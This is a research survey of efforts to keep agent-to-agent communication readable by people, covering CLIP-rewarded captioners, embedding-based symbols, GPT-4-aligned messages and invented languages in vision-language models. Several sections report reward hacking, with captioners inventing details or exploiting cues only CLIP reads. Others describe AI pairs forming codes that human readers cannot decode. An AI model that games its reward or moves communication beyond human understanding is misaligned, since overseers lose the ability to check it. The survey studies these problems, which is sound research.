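Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, applied the idea to photographs, with a listener trained on far more English. The listener was CLIP, which Levy and colleagues used to score translations and which was trained on 400 million pictures with their texts. The main speaker was ClipCap, a captioner that feeds CLIP's encoding of a picture into the language model GPT-2. One version of ClipCap was trained on COCO, the captioned photographs that Levy and colleagues also used, and the other on Conceptual Captions, about three million web pictures with their alternative text.

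The training used no captions, only pictures:

1. The captioner writes a caption for the target.
2. CLIP measures how well the caption matches the target and 99 random distractors.
3. The reward is the logarithm of the target's share of the total:

R = log [ e<sup>match(caption, target)</sup> / Σ e<sup>match(caption, picture)</sup> ], summing over all 100 pictures

4. REINFORCE adjusts the captioner's language parts, and CLIP stays unchanged.

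A true but vague caption gets a lower reward than a specific one. Suppose there are three pictures, a brown dog (the target), a black dog and a boat. If "a dog" scores 2, 2 and 0 on them, in that order, the target's share is 47% and the reward is −0.76. If "a brown dog" scores 3, 1 and 0, the share is 84% and the reward is −0.17.

Dessì and colleagues then measured how often CLIP found the target among 100 pictures, and how closely the captions resembled human ones. For the second they used CIDEr, a score for shared words and phrases that gives more weight to distinctive ones. Each cell of the table gives the figure before and after training with CLIP:

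| Captioner learned from | Tested on | CLIP finds the target | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | COCO | 74.2% → 84.8% | 108.6 → 105.4 |
| Conceptual Captions | Conceptual Captions | 82.5% → 94.4% | 87.2 → 55.3 |
| COCO | Conceptual Captions | 73.0% → 83.6% | 23.7 → 28.0 |
| Conceptual Captions | COCO | 73.4% → 81.6% | 37.0 → 53.2 |
| Conceptual Captions | Flickr photographs | 76.7% → 87.8% | 27.6 → 36.4 |

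CLIP found the target more often in every case. When the test images came from the same collection as the original training data, the captions became less like the human ones, slightly for COCO and drastically for Conceptual Captions. On other collections, they became more like the human ones.

Most of the sharp fall in CIDEr score probably reflects the captioner no longer imitating the style of web text. For one picture, the human text was "digital art selected for the #", and the original captioner reproduced it exactly. After training with CLIP, the captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". CIDEr penalises that change, but the new caption helps a reader who has to find the picture. The captioner's score on COCO also rose by 16 points, which would not have happened if its English had simply been getting worse.

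The vocabulary changed in the same direction. The adjectives most typical of the human texts included "new", "other" and "musical", while those most typical of the retrained captioner were mainly colours, such as "red", "green" and "blue".

### The test with people

Dessì and colleagues ran their human-listener test on Conceptual Captions. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read a caption and clicked on one of ten pictures. The nine distractors came from the pictures that CLIP rated most similar to the target, excluding near-duplicates. The test used 500 sets of pictures, each with three kinds of caption. Each participant answered 100 questions plus five easy control questions, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got more than one control wrong.

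| Caption | Target found |
|---|---|
| Original captioner | 36.2% |
| Human text from the web | 42.8% |
| Captioner trained with CLIP | 47.6% |
| Guessing | 10% |

The gain over the original captioner is solid, but the lead over the human texts is less certain. The percentages fit 238 and 214 correct answers out of 500, and that gap is only about one and a half times its standard error if the answers are treated as independent. The human texts were also a weak baseline, because they were written to accompany a web page, not to identify a picture among similar ones. The researchers didn't run the test on COCO, where the human captions describe what is visible.

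Captions that helped people find the target image weren't always accurate. For a picture of an avatar, the retrained captioner mentioned a bird with a pink nose. The avatar wasn't a bird, but the participant used the pink nose to find it. People can choose the right image using any clue that separates it from the distractors, so a correct choice doesn't show that the rest of the caption is true.

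### CLIP and people read captions differently

A frozen listener keeps messages readable only as far as it reads them as people do. The year before, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022), in *Communication breakdown*, had found a large difference. They used sets of ten nearly identical frames from the same video. ClipCap, which had never trained on reward, wrote a short caption for each target, and 36 participants and CLIP both tried to find the target from it. The researchers picked 1,044 cases so that CLIP would succeed in exactly half:

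| Captions written by | CLIP finds the target | People find the target |
|---|---|---|
| ClipCap | 50.0% | 12.8% |
| People | 16.3% | 54.3% |

People using ClipCap's captions to choose among ten candidates did hardly better than guessing. The captions were in ordinary English, describing for example a person holding a water bottle, but were often only loosely related to the frame. CLIP could still use differences in wording that meant nothing to people. ClipCap processes images with CLIP's own vision network, so it probably shared some of CLIP's associations, and the researchers tested no other pairing.

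Selecting the cases by CLIP's success exaggerates its advantage, but on the full set of 1,872 cases CLIP still did better with ClipCap's captions (27.9%) than with human ones (17.4%). So two systems can interpret English in a shared way that people don't, even if they have never played a referential game together. Some of CLIP's improvement in the 2023 experiment may therefore have come from clues that people miss, but not all of it, because people also improved.

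Making the game harder may push the captioner further towards CLIP's peculiarities. When Dessì and colleagues added ten similar distractors to each training round in their 2023 paper, CLIP's success on COCO rose only from 84.8% to 85.2%, while CIDEr fell from 105.4 to 98.7. On Conceptual Captions, both scores fell. They suspected that the captioner had overfitted to the frozen listener and suggested alternating between several listeners, much as Wang and colleagues had done.

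### Training for longer

Gaur, Singh and Tapaswi (2024), in *No Detail Left Behind*, repeated the training on COCO with the same kind of captioner, but for 100 passes through the data instead of 20. CLIP's success kept rising, by 7.9 points in all, while CIDEr fell by 15.4. Some of that fall was harmless, as when "a woman serving a hot dog to a man" replaced a vaguer caption that was closer to the human ones. In other cases the captioner invented details that helped CLIP find the picture.

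In captions for 10,000 pictures, the original captioner mentioned 1,255 objects that weren't there. The number fell to 1,033 after 20 training passes but rose to 1,102 after 100, undoing about a third of the improvement. These counts cover only objects, so they miss errors in colour and other attributes.

When Gaur and colleagues also used the reward to update the captioner's vision network, the captioner began to assign real attributes to the wrong objects. One caption described a train as red when the red object was a forklift. They attribute this to the listener, CLIP, which is poor at telling which adjective belongs to which noun. A caption with the right words in the wrong arrangement can therefore receive nearly as much reward as a correct one.

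The improved method trained the captioner on more detailed captions before the game, used sets of similar pictures that gradually grew larger, and added a reward for resembling human captions. On a new test with three very similar pictures, CLIP picked the target 50.8% of the time from the plain captioner's messages, 53.3% from those of Dessì's method and 67.7% from those of the improved method, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The small gain from Dessì's method suggests that random distractors seldom force a captioner to mention fine details. But CLIP both supplied the reward and judged the test, so the scores don't measure how much better people would do.

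### Captioners trained on retrieval in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied rewards of this kind to much larger models, and they have mostly changed how the reward works.

Dutta and Dukkipati (2025), in *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities*, returned to a listener that learns along with the speaker. Their speaker was a version of Qwen-VL, a model that already describes pictures in English, and the listener had to find the target among 1,250 pictures. CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, rose slightly from 82.2 to 83.0. This suggests that training didn't harm the captions' fluency or content, but the score can't show whether the speaker and listener formed a private agreement of the "Mike has a hat" kind, which is possible again when the listener learns.

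*Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the caption to search a large collection of described pictures, comparing text with text, instead of using a CLIP-like model to score how well the caption fits the picture. The reward is high if the five pictures found resemble the original and one another. A vague caption retrieves pictures that differ from one another, and a false one retrieves pictures unlike the original.

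For Qwen2.5-VL, a model with seven billion parameters, the share of questions about relations between objects that could be answered correctly from its captions rose from 24% to 44% on one benchmark. The captions also mentioned 76% of the objects in the pictures, up from 56%. But precision, the share of mentioned objects that matched the human descriptions, fell from 82% to 80%, and on a second benchmark from 85% to 79%. Precision also fell slightly for several other models. The new reward, like the older one, therefore still makes captions more detailed partly by letting in more mistakes.

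A follow-up by many of the same researchers, *Re³Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026), describes rewards based on CLIP-like models as "highly susceptible to reward hacking", meaning that captioners learn to raise the score without improving the caption. It also reports that training on the earlier search reward made captions less varied. The trained model did better than the original when each wrote one caption, but when each wrote many, the original model's best caption was better.

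*Re³Cap* uses retrieval to produce advice as well as a reward. The system searches once with the picture and once with the caption, then compares the descriptions it finds. Content found only by the caption's search is probably invented, and content found only by the picture's search is probably missing from the caption. During training, the captioner uses this advice to rewrite its caption, then learns to produce the improved version from the picture alone. On one benchmark, this improved the score for relations by 8.64% on average over ordinary reinforcement learning. The advice relies on similar pictures having similar contents, an assumption that is least reliable for the unusual details that would distinguish a picture from others like it.

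*CapRL* (2025) replaces the choice among pictures with questions. A language model reads the caption and answers questions such as what colour the frisbee is, and the captioner gets a higher reward when the answers are right. Unlike the referential game, this does not reward a clue that identifies the picture but answers none of the questions, such as the pink nose on a bird that wasn't there.

Some of this work still uses people as listeners. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) tests speakers that describe one thing within a picture, using four datasets of such descriptions. A Qwen model predicts which region is being described, and human participants click where they think the described thing is. Success rates are reported separately for the model and for people, so a speaker whose descriptions work only for the model would have a higher rate with it than with people.

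## Messages tied to word embeddings, for teams of people and agents

The captioners wrote sentences about one picture at a time. Agents that act together, such as robots searching a building, usually exchange much simpler messages at every step, often a single symbol from a fixed vocabulary. Their networks represent each symbol as a *one-hot* list. In a vocabulary of 100, symbol 17 is a list of 100 numbers with a 1 in the 17th place and 0s everywhere else.

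Any two one-hot lists are the same distance apart, √2. Symbol 17 is no nearer to symbol 18 than to symbol 90, even if the three mean "dog", "wolf" and "truck". The listener's network can learn to treat 17 and 18 alike, but only after enough rounds with both, because nothing in the lists shows that their meanings are similar. A new object has no symbol, and the listener wouldn't understand one if it were added. If noise corrupts a message, the listener is as likely to mistake "dog" for "truck" as for "wolf".

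Language models represent each word as a point in a space, given by a list of numbers called an embedding. Words that people use in similar ways have nearby points. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) gave agents symbols represented this way.

### Symbols as points

Tucker's speaker still has a limited vocabulary, but it sends a point:

1. The speaker's network gives every symbol a score.
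2. It adds a little random noise to the scores and picks the symbol with the highest one.
3. It looks up that symbol's row in a table of numbers and sends the row.
4. Training adjusts the table along with the rest of the network, so the symbols can move closer together or further apart.

The speaker can send only the points in its table. The listener, however, can receive any point, including one computed from a person's words.

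For agents that talked about ten classes of photograph, the researchers also placed a set of points by hand. Suppose a person says "puppy", a word the agents have never used, and an embedding model places it at (0.70, 0.22, 0.28). That position is invented, but the others are the researchers' own:

| Symbol | Point | Distance from "puppy" |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (0.75, 0.25, 0.30) | 0.06 |
| frog | (0.75, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.10 |
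| horse | (0.75, 0.25, 0.40) | 0.13 |
| cat | (0.75, 0.05, 0.30) | 0.18 |
| truck | (0.25, 0.90, 0.55) | 0.86 |

The nearest symbol is "dog". Similar inputs tend to lead the listener's network to similar choices, so it will probably treat "puppy" much like "dog", even though it doesn't measure these distances. If it does choose wrongly, it is more likely to pick another animal than a truck. How sensible the distances are depends on how the space was built. The points in the table separate animals from vehicles well, but they put dogs closer to frogs than to cats.

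### When unrelated symbols are good enough

Tucker and colleagues proved that one-hot symbols are a local optimum for resisting noise if the vocabulary has as many symbols as a message has numbers, all symbols are equally common and all mistakes are equally serious.

Real tasks often don't meet these conditions. Suppose there are three symbols, and confusing the first two doesn't reduce the reward. Giving both of them the point (1, 1, 0) and the third (0, 0, 1) increases the distance between the third symbol and the other two from 1.41 to 1.73. In a simulation with noise, this raised the average reward from 0.91 to 0.96.

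The agents found similar arrangements by themselves. In one task, the speaker saw which of nine landmarks was the target and the listener had to travel there. The landmarks stood in three groups of three, and the reward was the negative of the listener's distance from the target, so numbers closer to zero are better:

| Numbers in a message | Noise | Learned points | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | −60 | −96 |
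| 9 | none | −65 | −66 |
| 9 | strong | −100 | −132 |

When messages are three numbers long, a one-hot speaker has only three symbols for nine landmarks, while the other speaker can place nine points in the same space. With nine numbers and no noise, the two speakers did equally well. Under noise, the learned points for neighbouring landmarks moved closer together, so the listener mostly confused nearby landmarks.

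In another task, the researchers replaced the speaker's message with the average of two symbols. The listener often went to the midpoint between the places where each symbol alone would have sent it. Agents that use one-hot messages have no such intermediate messages.

### People as speakers and as readers

Tucker and colleagues then ran two tests with people, both based on a referential game with small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The listener chose between two photographs of different kinds. A correct choice scored 1, and confusing two animals or two vehicles scored 0.75.

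For the test with people as speakers, they trained each pair on eight classes, leaving out one animal and one vehicle. They fixed the speaker's symbols at the embeddings of the class names and gave it 100 examples of photographs with the right name. Meanwhile, 51 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote descriptions of photographs such as "puppy" or "furry". The researchers turned these into points and sent them to the trained listeners. Guessing would be right half the time:

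| Form of the message | Class names, familiar classes | Class names, new classes | People's descriptions, familiar classes | People's descriptions, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 96% | 50% | not possible | not possible |
| Fixed points from a language model | 93% | 58% | 70% | 56% |
| Fixed points placed by hand | 75% | 62% | – | – |
| Any list of numbers | 91% | 55% | 73% | 53% |

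Descriptions written by people worked fairly well for classes the listener knew, which the 2017 game had not tested. The result probably understates how well the descriptions could work, because the researchers sent a random description of the right class instead of one written for the specific photograph. Some descriptions were also wrong because the pictures were tiny. One person, for example, mistook a horse for an ostrich.

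The results for new classes are weak. The listener was right only 56% of the time, even though it always chose between an animal and a vehicle and so only needed to recognise which of the two a phrase was about. The hand-placed points did better on new class names because they kept the animals well apart from the vehicles, but worse on familiar classes because the animals' points were so close together that noise mixed them up.

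In the other test, people read the agents' symbols. The researchers trained new agents whose messages were two numbers, so each symbol was a dot on a flat map. Participants saw eight dots with English labels and a ninth without one, then chose which of two photographs the ninth dot most likely meant. One photograph showed an animal and the other a vehicle, from the two classes missing from the labels.

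Averaged over five trained models, participants chose correctly 70% of the time. With a map made from a language model's embeddings, they chose correctly 66% of the time, which is not a clear difference (p = 0.073). One of the five models had failed to learn the game, and its readers scored 49%. The other four averaged 75%. In all, 253 people took part.

This is evidence that people can interpret a symbol nobody has explained to them, but the task was easy because a dot among the animals must be the animal. The agents' map separated animals from vehicles partly because the researchers had put the grouping into the reward. People also need the eight labelled dots, so these messages are easier to learn than one-hot symbols but not readable at first sight.

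Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, studied teams of people and agents on standard benchmark tasks. People learned the agents' communication faster and better when the symbols were learned vectors than when they were one-hot vectors.

### Trading reward against detail and brevity

Reward alone still decides what Tucker's symbols mean. In a follow-up presented in 2022, Tucker, Levy and colleagues, in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, added two general pressures that researchers believe shape human languages. The agents' training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

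λ<sub>U</sub> × average reward − λ<sub>I</sub> × average KL(m<sub>x</sub> ‖ m̂<sub>c</sub>) − λ<sub>C</sub> × I(x; c)

Here x is what the speaker sees and c is the message. The middle term measures informativeness by comparing the speaker's belief about x, m<sub>x</sub>, with the belief a listener could form from the message, m̂<sub>c</sub>, regardless of the task. In practice, a network reconstructs x from the message, and training penalizes the squared error. I(x; c) is the complexity of the code, roughly the number of bits the message carries about x. Agents trained only for reward can settle on a code that works for only one task. If they are trained only for informativeness, they describe everything, and if they are trained only to reduce complexity, their messages convey nothing about x.

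Unlike the 2021 speaker, this one computes a region of the space, draws a point from it and sends the nearest stored symbol. If it drew the point given above for "puppy", it would send "dog". Raising λ<sub>C</sub> makes the speaker use fewer symbols without shrinking the vocabulary, so designers don't have to guess the right vocabulary limit in advance, as they did in the question-and-answer game about colour, shape and style.

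The researchers tested the method on colour. Their agents played a referential game with the 330 colours of the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 languages name them. The table gives the average dissimilarity between each human language and the agents' most similar code, where lower is closer:

| Training | Dissimilarity to the nearest human language |
|---|---|
| All three terms, symbols as points | 0.16 |
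| All three terms, one-hot symbols | 0.16 |
| Reward only, symbols as points | 0.42 |
| Theoretical optimum without a game | 0.18 |

The extra terms explain the similarity to human languages, because one-hot symbols did equally well. The reward-only agents scored badly partly because they always developed much the same code, which couldn't match 110 different languages. The agents also received the colours in a coordinate system built to reflect human perception, so some of the resemblance came from the input.

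The measure ignores names, so a code with a perfect score could still use "symbol 212" for red. In an earlier workshop version, *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022) compared distances between messages with distances between the colours they described. The correlation (r²) was 0.97 for points and 0.76 for one-hot symbols, which can only be identical or equally far apart. With points, a person who knew a few colour symbols could therefore estimate the others from their positions, though neither version tested this with people.

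### Borrowing sentences from a language model

Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, tied messages directly to English, in tasks where a team acts over many steps. Every agent is both speaker and listener, and each message is a list of 256 numbers with no fixed vocabulary. The method takes its English from GPT-4, then one of the leading language models:

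1. GPT-4 agents play the task through a text version. They know the rules but get no instructions on how to coordinate. At each turn they choose an action and write a message to the team.
2. The researchers store each message with what its writer saw and did, which gives between 1,893 and 2,550 examples per task.
3. An embedding model turns every stored sentence into 256 numbers.
4. New, much smaller agents learn the task by reinforcement, with a penalty whenever a message points in a different direction from the sentence GPT-4 wrote in the same situation.

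The loss that training minimises is:

L = L<sub>RL</sub> + λ Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> [1 − cos(c<sub>t</sub><sup>i</sup>, D(o<sub>t</sub><sup>i</sup>, a<sub>t</sub><sup>i</sup>))]

L<sub>RL</sub> is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. For agent i at step t, c is its message, o is what it sees, a is its action, and D looks up the embedding of the matching sentence. Suppose each message has only two numbers and the agent sends (3, 4). If the sentence's embedding is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the penalty is 0.04. If the embedding is (−4, 3), the cosine is 0 and the penalty is 1. If GPT-4 never encountered the situation, D returns all zeros, and the penalty does not push the message in any direction.

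In the *predator–prey* task, three agents on a five-by-five grid have to reach a prey that doesn't move. They see either the squares around them or only their own square. In the *search-and-rescue* task, three agents look for five bombs in five rooms. Each bomb needs wire cutters of certain colours in a certain order, and each agent carries only two of the three colours, so they have to ask each other for help.

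Alignment did not reduce the agents' reward. The aligned agents roughly matched the best of the other methods on predator–prey and finished search and rescue in fewer steps than any of them, with less variation between runs. Li and colleagues suggest that the sentences also taught the agents how to act, since the sentences come from capable players and depend on the action as well as the view. Some of the gain may therefore come from GPT-4's skill at the task rather than from the English-like code. When the weight λ was too high, the agents couldn't learn the task, and when it was too low, the messages drifted away from English.

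### Teammates the agents had never met

To test whether outsiders could work with these agents, Li and colleagues put two of them in a team with one GPT-4 Turbo agent. For messages to GPT-4, a program found the stored sentence whose embedding was closest and passed that on. GPT-4's replies went through the embedding model and reached the agents as numbers. The table shows the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better. The "unaligned" agents learned messages from which a network could rebuild what the sender saw, with no link to English:

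| Team | Predator–prey, sees neighbouring squares | Predator–prey, sees own square only | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three aligned agents | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
| Three GPT-4 agents | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Two aligned agents and GPT-4 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Two unaligned agents and GPT-4 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Two agents without messages and GPT-4 | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

The aligned agents clearly did better than agents without messages in the two harder tasks. Their lead over the unaligned agents is much less certain. In predator–prey, the leads of about two steps are only one to one and a half times their standard errors, because each figure averages 24 games with large variation. In search and rescue, the unaligned agents did better. Li and colleagues attribute this to harder tasks pushing messages more towards earning reward and less towards resembling English.

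The unfamiliar teammates also wrote much like the agents' training data, because the researchers used a GPT-4 model with similar prompts both to write the training sentences and to play the teammates. The test therefore shows that agents can work with teammates that write this way. Li and colleagues say they used GPT-4 to stand in for people because of limited time and resources. A person might use shorter messages, other words or no coordinates at all.

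### Close to a sentence, but which one?

On average, the agents' messages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the sentences GPT-4 wrote in the same situations. Whether a person could use the messages depends on how far apart the sentences for different situations are. A cosine of 0.81 is an angle of 36 degrees. If "prey at (1,0)" and "prey at (1,1)" have a cosine of 0.95, which is plausible for two sentences that differ in one digit, they are only 18 degrees apart, and a message 36 degrees from the right sentence can easily be closer to the wrong one.

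Li and colleagues left four prey positions out of training and tested whether the agents could still communicate about them. For a prey at (1,1), the example message is "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture". Its category has an average cosine similarity of 0.81, as high as the others, but a person who followed the message would go to the wrong square. The examples for the other three positions give the right coordinates.

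The word-overlap scores, which ran from 0.42 to 0.52 on BLEU (on a scale from 0 to 1), have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues present them as gains over unaligned agents, but they didn't test those agents because they expected chance-level scores. Chance-level scores would be above zero here, because the program always returns a sentence that GPT-4 wrote about the same small game, and any two such sentences are likely to share phrases like "prey location at".

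Alignment also depended on having example sentences for most situations. On a larger, ten-by-ten grid, the researchers supplied sentences for only some situations and measured how well the messages aligned in the rest. The cosine similarity was 0.67 when 75% of situations had sentences, 0.30 with 50% and 0.19 with 25%.

### Agents that speak a small language

Agents can instead send actual words. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) defines a tiny language for each task. In the predator–prey task, a sentence gives the direction of the prey an agent can see, such as "North" or "South East". A rule-based program produces the correct sentence for whatever an agent sees, and the agents learn to write and interpret these sentences while they learn the task.

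These agents did better than several kinds of agent with invented messages on all five tasks, and sent only about 1.2 words per message. A reimplementation of Li's method was usually the best of the other agents, but on a task that required precise information about landmarks it did no better than agents without messages. It used messages of four numbers where Li used 256, so the result may be due more to the small messages than to the method.

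Agents that learned to describe what they saw but couldn't communicate did better than agents that could do neither. This supports the idea that some of the gain in Li's experiment came from better learning, not from readable messages.

Toquebiau and colleagues also built teams of four from agents that had trained in separate groups. Agents aligned to sentence embeddings lost about as much performance as agents with no link to language, while agents that sent words lost less and still performed best. Mixed teams may also do worse because their members move differently, so misunderstanding may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result is some evidence that having messages near English sentences isn't enough for separately trained groups to understand each other.

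Messages in words have a drawback too, because somebody has to decide beforehand which facts matter and write rules to describe them. That is easy for compass directions but hard for a search of a collapsed building. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, presented at ICLR in 2026, combines the two approaches. Its agents compress what they see into discrete symbols and align those with human concepts using text from a language model. An extra training objective encourages the agents to understand one another.

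### Taking instructions from people

People can also send messages to the agents. Toquebiau and colleagues tested this by inserting words by hand into an empty version of predator–prey. When the message gave the prey's direction as north, the agents moved north more often than without a message. The effect was less clear for west, because these agents already tended to go west. The test shows that the words change behaviour in the right direction, but only the research team chose the messages.

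*Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) measures how often agents given instructions in ordinary language adopt goals that match the operator's intent, stay out of marked danger zones, and change plan within a few steps of a correction. Language guidance improved all three. These measures don't show whether people can understand the agents.

A team's score also can't show whether a person has learned from an agent's messages, because the score can rise when only the agent adapts. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), 119 people played alongside agents that adapt to a partner's way of playing. The adaptive agents produced higher team scores than two alternatives, and participants rated them as more fluent and trustworthy than one of those alternatives.

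A small change to Li's set-up would test understanding directly. A person would take GPT-4's place and receive, in different games, the translated sentences, sentences taken from other moments of play, or none. If the person did better with the translated sentences than with those from other moments, the messages would be conveying useful information. If both helped equally, the benefit would come from seeing plausible English.

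## Vision-language models that already speak English

Li's agents had to learn messages that resembled English, but vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, know English before the game starts. Two copies of such a model can play a referential game without further training, and their messages start out grounded in natural language. The messages may not stay grounded once the game rewards something other than good English.

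*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Llama 4 Maverick. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so later experiments with newer models are also relevant. The speaker and listener saw the same ten pictures in different orders, so guessing would win 10% of rounds. Each setting had 300 rounds, which keeps the standard error below three percentage points. The models' weights never changed, and all instructions came in the prompt. The pictures were flags (real and made-up), COCO photographs, and computer-drawn scenes of simple solids such as cubes and cylinders.

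### English with a word limit

In the first condition the speaker described the target in ordinary English, within a limit on the number of words. GPT-4o, playing with a copy of itself, did this:

| Pictures | Target found, one word | One-word messages that were invented words | Target found, up to 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 78% | 46% | 97% |
| Photographs | 91% | 14% | 100% |
| Solids | 50% | 64% | 95% |

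Nobody had asked for new words. They almost vanished as soon as GPT-4o could use two words, so the limit caused them.

A word counted as invented if neither a lexical database nor a language-processing program recognised it. This definition covers both words that readers can easily work out, such as GPT-4o's "Laptopcat" and "Surfdog" for photographs, and words that they can't, such as its "blorple" for a flag and "Zylo" for a scene of solids.

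The other copy did understand some of the invented words. If it had learned nothing from them and every ordinary word had succeeded, the pair would have found at most about 59% of the flags (54% + 4.6%) and 42% of the solids. They actually found 78% and 50%. Compounds such as "Surfdog" may account for much of the difference, but the published figures don't separate them from the nonsense words.

Inventing words does not by itself mean that agents communicate successfully. Pixtral invented a word in 75% of its one-word messages about flags, and its listener found the target 9% of the time. Even when allowed five words, it sometimes sent strings such as "zibu kuku yaya bibi". Qwen2-VL never invented a word and found 70% of the flags.

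### A dictionary for ten pictures

In the second condition, called "efficient", Carmeli and colleagues prompted the speaker to make up a concise language for the ten pictures. The speaker wrote a list of new words with English definitions and then used it to describe the target. In the published examples of this condition, the listener also received the list.

With messages of about ten characters, GPT-4o found 89% of the flags using the new language, against 79% using ordinary English. The new language also did better on the photographs at every message length. It had no consistent lead on the solids, where a single word often couldn't describe a scene of several objects.

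The invented words save less text than they seem to, because the comparison counts only the message and not the list that defines it. GPT-4o's lists had 10.6 entries on average, about one name for each picture, so they are codebooks like those of Kottur's agents with 64 symbols. One entry defined the six-character message "Rondak" as "A red background with a black-outlined circle", which has 45 characters. Since every round used new pictures, the pair wrote a whole list to send one word. A list like this saves text only when a pair uses it many times. If the listener has the list, the speaker might as well send the number of an entry.

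A few lists contained words whose meanings combine. In one, "zorp" meant a matte cylinder, "plok" a small cube, and "snarp" a zorp close to a plok.

Carmeli and colleagues also gave the messages to a listener that didn't know about the new language and read them as English. Its accuracy was 10 to 15 points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on the solids. In one published round, the message "Rondak" had no clear English meaning, and the uninformed listener picked the wrong flag. In another, "Redcross" was more misleading because it looked like English. The speaker had defined it as a red background with a white cross, for the Swiss flag, but the uninformed listener looked for a red cross. The three-object code has the same problem, since its symbol labelled "car" stands for the dog.

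### What people understood

Fifteen people then took the listener's place. They read GPT-4o's messages about made-up flags and chose among ten pictures, without seeing any list of definitions. The four models did the same task:

| Listener | English, up to five words | Invented language, one word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |
| Average of the four models | 80% | 47% |
| People | 85% | 43% |

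When invented words replaced English, people's scores fell by 42 points and GPT-4o's by 26. The GPT-4o listener was another copy of the speaker and had no more information than the participants, but it understood the new words much better. Carmeli and colleagues suggest that it may be better at the task, or better at decoding messages from a model built like itself. Its 12-point lead in English fits the first explanation, but that lead grew to 28 points with the invented words.

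The table can't show how much of the loss comes from the invented language, because the English messages could be five times as long. The right comparison would have been people reading one-word English messages. People also weren't given the definitions, which were in English and would presumably have made most of the words easy to read. When asked, the models could also develop messages that outsiders found hard to interpret.

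### Made-up words shared by people and a model

In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) let people help shape the language, whereas Carmeli's participants could only read what a model had already made up. The 27 things to talk about combined three shapes, three colours and three amounts. The starting words were random strings such as "watopo", so neither side could rely on English. Players learned words for 15 of the 27, then took turns as speaker and listener, with three distractors per round. They were free to change the words as they played. Fifteen pairs consisted of two people, fifteen of two copies of the language model Llama 3 70B, and fifteen of a person and the model.

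The model had a large advantage in learning because its prompt contained the vocabulary. In the practice stage, it matched words to things correctly 97% of the time, compared with 47% for people. In the game, where guessing would have won 25% of rounds, human pairs improved from winning 52% of rounds to 80%. The model pairs did well from the first round and then stopped improving. Mixed pairs ended lowest, at about 66%, though they were still improving.

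In the final test, 84% of the labels from human pairs were unique, against 62% from model pairs, which reused the same label for different things and also made their labels longer. Reuse lowers accuracy only slightly in this game. If 27 things share 17 labels, mostly two to a label, and the distractors are random, a target that shares its label appears alongside the other thing with that label in only about one round in nine. A guess is then right half the time, so accuracy falls by around four points.

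Languages from the mixed pairs were closer to the human ones in length, variety and number of unique labels. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner. This is encouraging for grounding, because a person in the loop can make a code more like those humans invent. But the words are human-like only in form, and an outsider would find them no easier to read than "pufepufe", which one human pair wrote for two green shapes.

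### A code written down in two prompts

If two agents' shared conventions are written in a prompt, a person can read them there. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) built such a pair from models by different developers, with GLM-5 as the speaker and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the listener.

The objects were strings of four letters from an alphabet of eight, which makes 4,096 of them. A message was 12 symbols long, with two symbols to choose from, so there were exactly 4,096 messages. The listener chose among eight candidates. Learning worked like this:

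1. The pair plays, and both agents learn only whether the round succeeded.
2. Each agent's prompt shows its last 19 rounds, far too few for a full codebook.
3. From time to time, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads one agent's scored rounds and proposes new instructions for that agent. A separate job does the same for the other agent, and neither job sees the other's rounds.
4. The new instructions replace the old ones if they score better on a set of test objects.

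The pair developed a compositional code with three symbols for each letter. The object "zjvx" became ggm mgm gmm mmm, so z was ggm and j was mgm. The listener was right 90.6% of the time on objects that had never come up in play. This test left out the record of recent rounds, so the code came from the instructions alone. A listener that didn't know the code could reach 58.9% by noticing when a message repeats a block, since the object must then repeat a letter.

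Both sets of instructions contained the same code in plain text, so someone who wants to follow Anand's pair only has to read them. They are a good but imperfect guide, because the speaker used the usual block for a letter about 95% of the time.

The second game was much harder. It had 216 objects, each made of three letters from an alphabet of six, and messages of eight binary symbols. Encoding each letter separately takes three symbols per letter, or nine in total, which is one too many. The speaker can still give every object its own message by treating the whole object as a number in base 6 and writing that number in binary, but then no part of the message stands for any one letter. With k = 3, b = 5 and q = 4, "kbq" is 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142, which is 10001110 in binary.

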